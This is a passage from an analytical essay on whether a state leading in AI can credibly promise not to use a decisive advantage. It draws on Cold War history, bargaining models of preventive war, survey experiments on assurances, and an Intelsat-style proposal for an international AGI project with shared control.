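A rival has much less reason for such confidence. Glaser argues that Ikenberry's theory is "inward looking" because it explains relations among the order's members but little about states outside it. In a shorter version of the argument, Glaser (2019) calls binding "irrelevant" to the Soviet case, since the West designed its main security institutions to balance the Soviet Union, not to include it. The United Nations was a partial exception, because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council. The United States did make Moscow two large offers in the first years after the war.

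The first concerned the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though it had only about nine. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission under which the United States would give up this monopoly. The plan is probably the closest precedent for a leader offering to put a decisive technology under international control.

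Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect all other nuclear work. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge.

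The order of the steps favoured the United States. States would first have to agree on controls and penalties and put them into effect, including inspections and a survey of the world's uranium. The United States would share its knowledge with the authority in stages. It would give up its bombs only when the system was working, and in practice it would have a large say in deciding when that was.

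The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open a closed country while its rival was still armed. Inspectors would have learned where its mines and factories were, information that American bomber crews could have used to find targets. If Congress or a later president had then refused to complete the deal, Moscow could not have taken back what it had revealed. Soviet officials also expected a majority friendly to the United States to run the authority, and without the veto they could not have blocked its decisions. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll.

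The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Each government wanted the other to bear the risk during the transition. In December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

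A fairer sequence might not have saved it. The historian David Holloway judges in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if the Americans had told him about theirs earlier. Stalin made the project urgent after Hiroshima, and his scientists, helped by spies inside the American programme, tested a bomb in August 1949. The case therefore cannot show how a rival less determined to match the leader would respond to a good offer.

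The American atomic monopoly did little to reassure allies either. In August 1946 a new American law stopped the government from sharing atomic weapons secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. In January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. Britain depended on American money and would soon depend on American protection, but it did not want to rely on the United States for atomic weapons.

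### Why Moscow refused the Marshall Plan

The second offer came with the recovery programme of June 1947, which did not formally exclude the Soviet Union. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov took about a hundred advisers to Paris to discuss it with Britain and France. Scott Parrish and Mikhail Narinsky, who worked in Soviet archives that opened after the Cold War, found that the Soviet government took the offer seriously at first (*New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, 1994).

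Moscow had conflicting advice about the Marshall Plan. The economist Evgenii Varga thought that the United States needed to export on credit to avoid a slump at home, so Moscow might get loans on good terms. Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, warned that the plan would create a West European bloc against the Soviet Union.

The talks made Novikov look right. Britain and France wanted a joint programme, for which each country would disclose its resources, but Molotov wanted each government to submit its own list of needs without outside review. Intelligence reports from London then suggested that the British and Americans had already agreed on the main lines of the plan, including a central place for German industry. Molotov walked out on July 2. Stalin had wanted East European governments to attend the next conference, but he changed his mind and forced Czechoslovakia to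 withdraw its acceptance.

Parrish concludes that Stalin's reaction was largely defensive, because he feared losing his hold on Eastern Europe and facing a rebuilt Germany inside a Western bloc. Those fears had some basis. George Kennan had advised framing the offer so that the East Europeans would either exclude themselves or loosen their economies' ties to Moscow. The British and French foreign ministers privately told American diplomats that they hoped the Soviets would refuse. But Stalin was also defending his control over countries that had not freely chosen it, and the United States could hardly have eased his fear of losing that control without accepting it.

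France thought joint Western management made Germany's industrial recovery safer, but the Soviet Union saw it as adding German industry to a hostile coalition. Institutions that tie a leader's allies together can therefore reduce the allies' fear of one another while increasing the rival's fear of them all.

### The Soviet retreat from Germany

The best example of the institutions reassuring a rival comes from 1989 to 1991. The Soviet Union had about 340,000 troops in East Germany and still held legal rights there as a victor of 1945. In 1990 it agreed to withdraw the troops and to let a united Germany belong to NATO. Ikenberry claims that Western institutions help explain this. He argues that Soviet leaders could see that these institutions made the West less likely to exploit the Soviet Union, so they conceded sooner, and on terms better for the West, than they otherwise would have.

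The record of a meeting in Moscow on February 9, 1990, gives this some support. Secretary of State James Baker asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO, with no American forces, or one tied to NATO. Gorbachev replied that the best way to keep Germany from rearming was to keep it within European structures. He did not formally accept German membership in NATO for several more months.

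Gorbachev's reply, however, was about binding Germany, not about the United States binding itself. He saw the American presence as a check on a country that had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, which resembles Glaser's account of why Britain and France had wanted the Americans in Europe. His reply is good evidence that a rival can value an institution that restrains one of the leader's allies, but weaker evidence that the rival trusted the leader.

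Moscow had other reasons to agree. East German voters had chosen parties that favoured rapid unification, and the Soviet economy was failing. West Germany promised 12 billion marks towards the cost of withdrawing and rehousing the Soviet troops, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion. The Soviet Union also kept more than 30,000 nuclear warheads. If it had misjudged Western intentions, it would have lost influence and territory, but the West could not have invaded it without risking annihilation.

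The settlement included specific limits. In a treaty signed in September 1990, Germany renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and confirmed that it would keep its armed forces to 370,000. The treaty also barred foreign troops and nuclear weapons from the former East Germany. These terms have lasted, partly because no German government has badly wanted to break them.

### What Gorbachev heard about NATO

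The treaty contained no promise about NATO's growth beyond Germany. At the February meeting Baker had spoken of NATO's jurisdiction moving "not one inch" to the east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999, and three former Soviet republics joined in 2004. Russian leaders have accused the West of breaking its word ever since.

Mark Kramer, in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009), used declassified records to argue that nobody promised Moscow that NATO would not enlarge. Baker and Gorbachev were discussing East German territory. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, still existed, and in Kramer's account the negotiators never discussed admitting its other members to NATO.

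Joshua Shifrinson disagreed in *Deal or No Deal?* (2016). He argued that American officials repeatedly led Moscow to expect that NATO would not expand, while some of them privately wanted to keep the option open. In his view, a spoken assurance can count as a commitment because governments often rely on informal understandings. His evidence included the "one inch" remark and wider talk of a cooperative Europe in which the West would respect Soviet interests.

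Kramer has the better case on what the two governments formally agreed, and Shifrinson on what a Soviet official might reasonably have inferred. Gorbachev's later comments support both arguments. He said in 2014 that NATO expansion had not been discussed in those years, but he also said it violated the spirit of the assurances Moscow had received.

Shifrinson's point is more worrying for a rival considering an offer of restraint. Gorbachev had leverage while Soviet troops were still in Germany, but he did not use it to get a written limit on NATO expansion. By the time the alliance expanded, Russia had withdrawn the troops and was much weaker. Even if Kramer is right that nobody lied, the assurances left the Soviet side with expectations it could not enforce.

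### The conditions for reassurance

The United States fairly clearly reassured its allies in Western Europe and, to a lesser extent, Japan. They doubted its word on some matters, such as money and atomic secrets, but did not fear that it would conquer them. They faced a more dangerous neighbour, already thought American intentions mostly benign, and had something the United States wanted. What they had to offer seems to have affected how far the United States was willing to bind itself. Ikenberry explains that it wanted less from East Asia than from Europe, so it saw less need to give up freedom of action there.

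The United States showed much less restraint towards states outside this group. Ikenberry, in *A World of Our Making*, acknowledges that as the American order spread into Asia, Latin America and the developing world, its liberal logic gave way to "more traditional imperial and great-power domination". The United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 while it was consulting its NATO allies in Paris about their common defence. An unaligned government could not treat American restraint towards France as evidence of its own safety.

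The Soviet Union took a large risk in reliance on Western assurances only in 1990, when it was weak and needed money, and when its leader already wanted better relations. Its nuclear arsenal limited how much it could lose if those assurances proved false. China has a nuclear arsenal too, but a decisive strategic advantage in AI would include the ability to overcome it. A Chinese government that feared such an advantage would judge American promises without the protection that Gorbachev had.

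## Can a state credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage?

China would have to judge an American promise of restraint before the United States gained a decisive AI advantage, because China might be unable to respond if the promise were later broken.

### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of this difficulty in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is wasteful, so two governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fail is that governments bluff about their strength and their willingness to fight, so each may misjudge the other. Another is the commitment problem, in which even governments that agree on all the facts may be unable to settle because one of them will later have both the power and a motive to break the deal.

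Fearon gives the example of Russia before 1914, whose army was growing quickly. Austria-Hungary and Germany feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia could have promised to hold back, to try to remove this reason for attacking it, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy, so Russia would have been drawn into one whatever it had first intended. Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it probably made Germany more willing to risk war.

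In Fearon's argument, the two governments understand each other's motives perfectly, those motives never change, and neither government has to be malicious. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. China might likewise be confident that the United States would never invade it, and still expect an overwhelmingly strong United States to dictate terms over Taiwan.

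Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that a shift in power causes war in this way only if it exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. Suppose two states are dividing benefits worth 100 units, a war would destroy 20 of them, and each state has an even chance of winning. By fighting now, the declining state can expect half of the remaining 80 units, or 40. If it waits until the rising state's chance of winning is 90%, the rising state can insist on 72 units, because it could expect that much from a war. That leaves the declining state only 28, so it does better by fighting now.

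If the rising state's chance of winning rose only to 60%, it could insist on 48 units, leaving 52 for the declining state, which would wait. When both states care a great deal about the future, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that a war destroys. If d is 20%, any rise of more than 25 percentage points meets this condition.

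The speed of the shift matters too. If power shifts slowly, the rising state has years to appease the declining one with immediate concessions, but if it shifts suddenly, the rising state can offer little except promises about its future behavior. An AI breakthrough that gave one country a decisive advantage within months would therefore be close to the worst case.

Fearon writes that a rising state can avoid this problem by limiting its own new strength, and may want to if that saves it from attack. European powers sometimes did something like this when they gained territory and let their neighbours make compensating gains.

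### The model in *Demonstrating Restraint*

In Powell and Fearon's models, each state knows what the other wants. In the appendices to *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest model a leader that is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. A restrained leader gains nothing from dominating its rival, while an aggressive one gains an amount V_D.

The game has three moves:

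1. The leader chooses a signal of size m. The simplest is a public promise not to dominate the rival, with a penalty of m for breaking it.
2. The rival sees the signal, and either starts a preventive war or waits.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, and either uses it to dominate the rival or leaves it unused.

Each side loses c in a preventive war. The rival loses V_B if it is dominated. V_B is larger than c, so the rival would rather fight than be dominated. The table uses c = 20, V_B = 100 and V_D = 100. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

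| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival starts a preventive war | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Leader dominates the rival | −m | 100 − m | −100 |
| Leader leaves its advantage unused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that there is no penalty, so an aggressive leader would certainly dominate. The rival loses 20 if it fights, while its expected loss from waiting is 100 times the chance that the leader is aggressive. It therefore waits only if it puts that chance at 20% or less.

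A penalty can remove an aggressive leader's incentive to break its promise. With a penalty of 60, the leader still gains 40 by breaking it, and with a penalty of 99 it still gains 1, so it breaks the promise in both cases. At 100 it gains nothing, and Patell and Guest assume that a leader with nothing to gain keeps its word. The promise therefore holds only if the penalty m is at least as large as V_D. The rival can then safely wait even if it is sure that the leader is aggressive.

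Partial penalties are probably more useful in practice than in the model, where they have no effect because the rival knows exactly how much an aggressive leader would gain. A real government would have to guess. If Beijing thought the gain was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200 units, it would expect a penalty of 100 to deter an aggressive leader half the time. A 30% chance of facing an aggressive leader would then mean only a 15% chance of domination, and waiting would be Beijing's better choice.

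It is still hard to see where a large enough penalty would come from. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain from it. A state with a decisive advantage might also no longer need the cooperation that foreign governments withhold from promise-breakers. And if powerful AI made the leader many times richer, a fine that looks enormous today could become trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They think a country that ruled by force would still give up the goodwill it could have had by out-innovating everyone, but they do not expect that loss to be enough of a deterrent by itself.

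### Why money spent in advance does not help

A promise backed by a penalty is one kind of costly signal, an action that gives information about intentions, or changes incentives, because it exposes the actor to a loss. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's classification of costly signals into four kinds, which differ in when the leader incurs the loss and whether its later conduct affects the size of that loss.

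| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Invented example | Can it hold back an aggressive leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A treaty whose members would cut off trade with a violator | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | A large gift to a global health fund | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yearly payments to the same fund that it cannot cancel | No |
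| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a neutral country | Yes, if the deposit is at least V_D |

Sunk costs show that a state is sincere only when a sincere state would pay more than an insincere one. This is true in many other settings. For example, a country that moves troops to a border at great expense shows that it cares about the dispute, because a country that didn't care would not pay. But a state that plans to break a promise of restraint would pay more to have it believed than a state that plans to keep it, just as a burglar would pay a larger non-refundable fee for the keys to a house than an honest house-sitter would.

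Suppose the rival will attack unless the leader spends m in advance. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 units, because it would lose 20 in a war. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because it would avoid that loss and then gain 100 from domination. Any sum a restrained leader would spend, an aggressive one would spend too. If the rival asked for 15, both would spend it, and if it asked for 121, neither would, so in both cases the rival wouldn't learn which kind of leader it faced.

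Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Once the leader has the advantage, these costs are the same whether or not it dominates, so they give it no reason to hold back.

In the basic model, penalties do not reveal the leader's type either, because both types prefer making the promise to fighting a war. Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive leader fears that the rival will catch up and become dangerous if it leaves its advantage unused. If the leader considers that outcome worse than a preventive war, and the penalty is at least 120, it refuses to make the promise and accepts the war. The rival can then tell the two types apart, but only by fighting the aggressive one. In most cases, the rival would be better off with a penalty that restrained both types, even though it would not learn which type it faced.

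The rival in this model can only attack or wait, so an aggressive leader can more easily profit from pretending to be cooperative. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can also hedge by containing the rising state in limited ways short of war. Hedging reduces the rising state's incentive to send dishonest signals, so its cooperative signals become easier to believe. China, for instance, could hedge by building more missile submarines or disconnecting important networks from the internet. This is a good reason to doubt that advance signals are always worthless. But a hedge helps only while it would still offer some protection, and a decisive strategic advantage would by definition overcome it.

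### When the government changes

Patell and Guest's other main worry is type shift, a change in the leader's intentions after it makes its promise. An election might bring in a more aggressive government, or the same officials might become more ambitious as domination became possible. No American official has ever held such power, so a rival may find it safer to assume the worst.

Suppose the rival is sure that today's leader is restrained, but thinks there is a probability p that the leader will be aggressive by the time the advantage arrives. Waiting then has an expected loss of p × V_B, while war means a loss of c. The rival waits only if p is at most c/V_B. With c = 20 and V_B = 100, the limit is 20%. A rival that gave each presidential election a one-in-ten chance of producing an aggressive government could tolerate two elections before the advantage arrived, because the combined chance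 would be 19%. A third election would raise it to about 27%, and the rival would attack.

That limit is too high if the rival has doubts about the present government. If both types of leader make the same promise, the promise should not make the rival more confident. If the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that today's leader is already aggressive, the chance of facing an aggressive leader later is 10% plus 90% of p, and the rival waits only if p is at most about 11%.

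A larger problem is that the formula counts the full loss of 100 whenever the leader becomes aggressive, as if the penalty had disappeared. A promise backed by a penalty works only if the penalty is large enough to hold back an aggressive leader. If the penalty is 110 and domination is worth 100, a newly aggressive government would lose 10 units by dominating the rival, so it would also hold back. Patell and Guest nevertheless present type shift as something that can break down such a promise.

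A change of government therefore matters if the penalty was already too small. With a penalty of 60, only the old government's goodwill protected the rival, and that goodwill was lost with the election. A change also matters if the new government has more to gain. A government that valued domination at 150 units would gain 40 even after a penalty of 110. Or it might weaken the penalty first, perhaps by repealing the law that imposed it. Patell and Guest allow for this when they write that the original costs may no longer be enough to bind decisions once the advantage arrives. The p in their formula should then be the probability that the leader's gain will exceed its penalty when the advantage arrives, which may be much lower than the probability of an aggressive government.

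Evidence that today's president is peaceful would lose most of its value at the next election, so a leading state should try to prove that domination would bring a penalty large enough to deter even the worst plausible successor. A measure that made domination physically impossible would be better still, because it would work no matter how much a successor stood to gain.

Libya illustrates how little an assurance may be worth without a penalty for breaking it. Before dismantling his small nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi sought and received assurances in 2003 that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States used force against his government. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, say that it arguably broke its word. By then the United States had a different president and Libya was in an uprising, but Gaddafi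 had already given up the programme and had little left with which to punish Washington.

### If the advantage may never arrive

So far the rival has been certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage unless someone stops it. Patell and Guest's equations leave out any doubt the rival has about this, but the following extension includes it.

Let q be the probability that the advantage arrives if the rival waits, and let p be the probability that the leader would then use it to dominate. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then q × p × V_B. The rival holds back if this loss is at most c, so p can be as high as c/(q × V_B).

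| Chance that the advantage arrives (q) | Highest chance of domination that the rival will tolerate (p) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

A rival has much less reason to go to war if it doubts that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. If it put the chance at one in four, it would stay at peace even if it thought the leader would probably abuse the advantage. At one in five or less, it would need no reassurance about the leader's intentions. A rival also has less reason to fight if it expects the advantage to be temporary. If it expected to catch up within a few years, and so put its loss at 40 units instead of 100, it would tolerate a 50% chance of domination even if it was sure the leader would gain the advantage.

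The rival's doubt makes the rival more willing to take the risk beforehand, but it does not restrain a leader that gets the advantage. At that point q is no longer uncertain, and the penalty must still be at least V_D to hold back an aggressive leader.

A promise that is good enough this year may also fail later, even if the leader keeps it and does nothing to alarm its rival. If AI systems kept improving and q rose from 25% to 50%, the chance of domination that the same rival would tolerate would fall from 80% to 40%.

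Patell and Guest also assume that an attack always works. If it stopped the advantage only half the time, the rival would have half as much to gain from attacking, and every limit below 100% in the table would double, up to a maximum of 100%. Sabotage would bring the rival much smaller losses than war. If it always worked and the rival lost 2 units by it, it would be worth trying when the chance of domination was above 2%, with q at 100%. If it worked one time in ten, the limit would be back at 20%. Reassurance may therefore prevent a war without preventing sabotage, let alone theft.

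Doubt about what the leader is secretly doing can also be dangerous. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters that investment and peace holds. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may try to present the new balance of power as a fait accompli, and its adversary, knowing this, may strike without conclusive evidence. A Chinese government could wait if it thought a decisive AI system was scientifically unlikely, but it might strike if it suspected, even wrongly, that a hidden data centre was close to producing one.

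### Does a larger lead make binding easier?

Ikenberry predicts that states will bind themselves more when the gap in power is wider, but in Patell and Guest's model a wider gap makes a promise harder to believe. A wider gap raises V_D, because the leader can take more from a helpless rival, and lowers m, because other states have fewer ways to punish the leader.

Suppose a country with a moderate AI lead could gain 30 units by dominating a rival but would lose 40 in trade and alliances. It would keep a promise of restraint. With a decisive lead, it might gain 100 and lose only 10, so it would break the promise.

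The two arguments partly answer different questions. Ikenberry explains when states will want a binding agreement, and a weak state may want one that it only half trusts. The Netherlands in 1949 could not have stopped the United States from becoming powerful, so it had little to lose by joining NATO. A state that fears a future AI advantage can still attack. If it expects the gap to widen, it may want an agreement more, but it also has a stronger reason to attack while it can.

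The leading states in Ikenberry's account also expect to decline, so they have something to lose by breaking their word. Patell and Guest's reasoning becomes more convincing as the lead becomes more decisive and permanent. In 1945 the American lead was enormous, but it was far from decisive against the Soviet army in Europe.

Some historical evidence supports the view that strength makes a state's assurances less credible. Cebul and colleagues cite political scientist Thomas Christensen's study of the Korean War. When American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, the move convinced Mao Zedong that the United States was aggressive and that war with it was inevitable. He then dismissed American promises of restraint. Mao was reacting to how the United States used its power as well as to the power itself. Historical cases often combine the two, but experiments can separate them.

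### Experiments on promises of restraint

Cebul and colleagues ran such an experiment in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China calls the Diaoyu Islands. China threatened to act if the United States refused, but said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Participants answered as if they were advising the government.

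The researchers varied two details at random. Some participants read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide another group of islands, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely China was to challenge American forces in the region even if the United States gave up the islands. The researchers used these ratings to measure how far people believed China's assurance.

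Chinese military superiority lowered belief in China's assurance by about 0.18 points and raised belief in its threat by about 0.40 points. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by 0.34 points and had no detectable effect on belief in the threat, so a strong state can apparently become more trustworthy without looking weak. People who read that China had kept its word to Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist its demand.

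The direction of these effects supports Patell and Guest's worry about power, but in this scenario a good record more than made up for superior strength, which is fairly encouraging. The researchers also found no sign that a good record helped a strong China less than a weak one. But the effects were small, and the record a participant read about accounted for less than 2% of the variation in belief.

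The Vietnam detail also made it unclear what participants were reacting to, because a China that had gone back on its agreement had both broken its word and behaved more aggressively. A later survey experiment kept the behaviour the same. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about a future in which either China or Japan announced a massive military build-up. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

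This extra information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, but lowered belief in Japan's by only 0.16 points, from 3.07 to 2.91. Americans seem to hold a broken promise against a rival much more than against an ally. If Chinese officials judge the United States the same way, an American government that broke a promise would lose more credibility in Beijing than in Tokyo.

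Although the participants became less inclined to believe the country that had broken its word, they were no less willing to work with its government. If other states react like this, a leader that broke its promise would face more scepticism about its next one but might lose little else, in which case m in the model would be small.

For a promise to be credible, the adversary must also recognise that the leader would be penalised for breaking it. In an experiment with 1,404 participants in the United States, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, found that people in a threatened country recognise when a foreign leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. The study tested threats, though, and voters who would punish a president for looking weak may not punish one for dominating a rival.

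All three experiments asked ordinary Americans about familiar kinds of military power. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction as the public, though perhaps more or less strongly, but nobody has run these experiments on the Chinese officials who would have to decide. The participants also imagined a China that was stronger in one region and that other countries could still resist. A good record in such disputes shows how a state behaves when breaking its word has consequences, and a decisive advantage might remove those consequences. We also can't tell from a shift of 0.34 points on a five-point scale whether a government that would fight at a 21% risk of domination now puts the risk at 19%.

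## What could an AI leader do to bind itself?

Other states have more reason to believe a promise of restraint if someone besides the leader can enforce it, or if breaking it would be physically difficult. A state with a commanding lead in AI could share control of its systems, tighten its own laws, build limits into its models and chips, or hand over property that it would lose by breaking the promise. Patell and Guest doubt that any one measure would be enough and suggest combining several.

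### Shared control: the case of Intelsat

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a global network alone. Instead, in 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, and they owned the network jointly. Foreign governments had put little pressure on Washington to share, but American officials wanted to win over developing countries in the contest with the Soviet Union, and a network imposed by one country would have served that purpose badly. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, recommends Intelsat as a model for AI.

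Members invested in proportion to their expected use of the satellites, and their votes matched their investment. The United States made the most international telephone calls, so it started with 60.1% of the votes. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, held the American share and managed the system.

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan held exactly 8.5% between them, so with their support the United States could then outvote all of Europe. It could also veto anything, because the rules kept its share above 50% however many countries joined. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

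The Europeans still resented the arrangement. *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT* (Shifflet, 1985) reports a European industry group's complaint that Europe supplied 28% of the capital and received less than 4% of the spending. Intelsat gave contracts to the best bidder, and American companies had the technology. The State Department also stopped them from sharing information with possible military uses, which some members saw as an excuse to protect a monopoly.

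The 1964 agreement was temporary, and talks on a permanent one began in 1969. The American delegate, Leonard Marks, said that the United States had never used its veto and never would. A European spokesman asked why Marks then wanted the veto written into the agreement. By then France and Germany were planning their own satellites, and Intelsat needed Europe's telephone traffic. Comsat resisted giving up control more than the State Department did, and private AI companies might also resist more than their government does.

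The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board, and Comsat lost its management role by 1979. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors. With 40% of the votes, the United States could still block a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, 17 governors could overrule it.

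| Year | American share | Limits on American control |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60.1% of votes | Important decisions needed another 8.5% to 12.5% |
| 1969 | 53% of ownership | The same |
| 1973 | At most 40% of board votes | Nearly all the other governors together could overrule it |
| Mid-1980s | 24% of board votes | The same |
| 1996 | 19% of investment | 139 members, who usually decided by consensus |

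*The New Cable-TV Act* gives the figure for the mid-1980s, and *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the one for 1996. The American share fell partly because other countries joined and used the system more. The United States had also expected its technological lead to shrink, and had accepted less influence later in return for a quick start and control over the early decisions. Its reasoning was close to that of Ikenberry's declining leader.

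Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes give up real control over an important technology. But the United States gave up very little military power. The 1971 agreement did not apply to separate satellites that a member used only for national security, and any member could leave on three months' notice.

The United States also found a way around the commercial restrictions. The agreement required a member that wanted a separate international system to consult Intelsat and avoid doing it significant economic harm, but Intelsat could only make recommendations. In his *Memorandum on International Communications Satellite Systems* (1984), President Ronald Reagan determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest" and promised to consult. American companies could then compete with Intelsat, which their government had founded. The members privatised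 Intelsat in 2001.

The United States invited its rival, the Soviet Union, to discuss membership in 1963, but the Soviet Union never joined. It did not want to take part in a commercial system under American control, and its small share of international traffic would have given it about 1.5% of the ownership. In 1971 it set up a much smaller network, Intersputnik.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Under its tentative proposal, the founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training the most advanced models outside the project.

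The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that agreed to stop training such models, and sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Releasing model weights, deploying a model or changing the basic rules for its behaviour would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The United States would therefore need at least five partners for a major decision but could block any decision by itself.

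The partners' power to refuse matters most for restraint. If Washington wanted to deploy a model that could disable China's power grid, four of the eight could stop it. To enforce a refusal, Forethought would put half of the project's data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree before the weights could be used.

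The American government could still send soldiers into the data centres on its own soil and disconnect the switches. It might also have a complete copy of the weights, because a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. The partners could respond by shutting down the other half of the computing power. That would be a serious loss, but the remaining half might be enough for a government that already had a decisive advantage. They could also cut off chip-making equipment, which would hurt the United States over years but do little to stop an attack that took a day. If any founder could use a switch alone, a rival could close the whole project by hacking or blackmailing a single government.

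The timing is also less favourable than it was for satellites. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat's members renegotiated while the American lead was shrinking, but AGI could make the United States much stronger just before the new talks began. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance were growing.

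This plan would give allies a formal say, a share of the profits and some physical control. They would also start with more leverage than they had in 1964, because the United States now relies on foreign chip supplies and needed no comparable foreign technology then.

China would have less reason to feel safe. Even if it joined and bought every share on sale, it could not block a major decision with its own votes. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would promise cooperative outsiders not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, but only members could enforce the promise. A further problem, according to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, is that outsiders can threaten one leading country more easily than a group of governments that controls the whole chip supply chain. America's allies would gain some control over Washington by joining, but Beijing would lose them as independent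 suppliers.

### Domestic law

An American president can start a military operation without asking Congress first. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress authorises them. Presidents have avoided the deadline by arguing that an operation did not amount to "hostilities", as the Obama administration did during the 2011 air strikes on Libya.

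Patell and Guest suggest a law that would make the president consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. A stronger version would give Congress authority over the decision. Members of Congress introduced bills to reform war powers in 2014, 2021 and 2023, and none passed. A new law would also need to cover short attacks carried out without soldiers. The 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. If AI systems disabled a country's missiles and communications in an afternoon, with no soldiers taking part, the president could argue that a law with that wording did not apply.

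The rules on covert action have similar gaps. The president must normally notify the intelligence committees before an operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", a small group of congressional leaders, and can extend that secrecy after 180 days. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which Congress and the White House have interpreted differently. Patell and Guest would replace that phrase with a fixed deadline, abolish the extension and involve the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation might count as a use of force.

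Patell and Guest also propose changes to special access programmes, which protect the Defense Department's most sensitive weapons. The defense secretary can exempt a programme from normal reporting, so that only the chair, the senior opposition member and two staff members of each relevant congressional committee learn the details. They would end such exemptions for weapons that AI helped to develop. The department could also declare that it would use these weapons only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest warn that any of these changes might lead other governments to think new weapons were coming.

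These laws would mostly take away the president's ability to act quickly and in secret. Congress could object to an operation it knew about, or refuse to pay for it, but notification alone would not give it a veto. The laws would therefore be most useful to Americans worried about an uncontrolled executive, and to allies with good contacts in Washington. A Chinese official could read the laws but not the classified reports, and so could not tell whether the president was complying.

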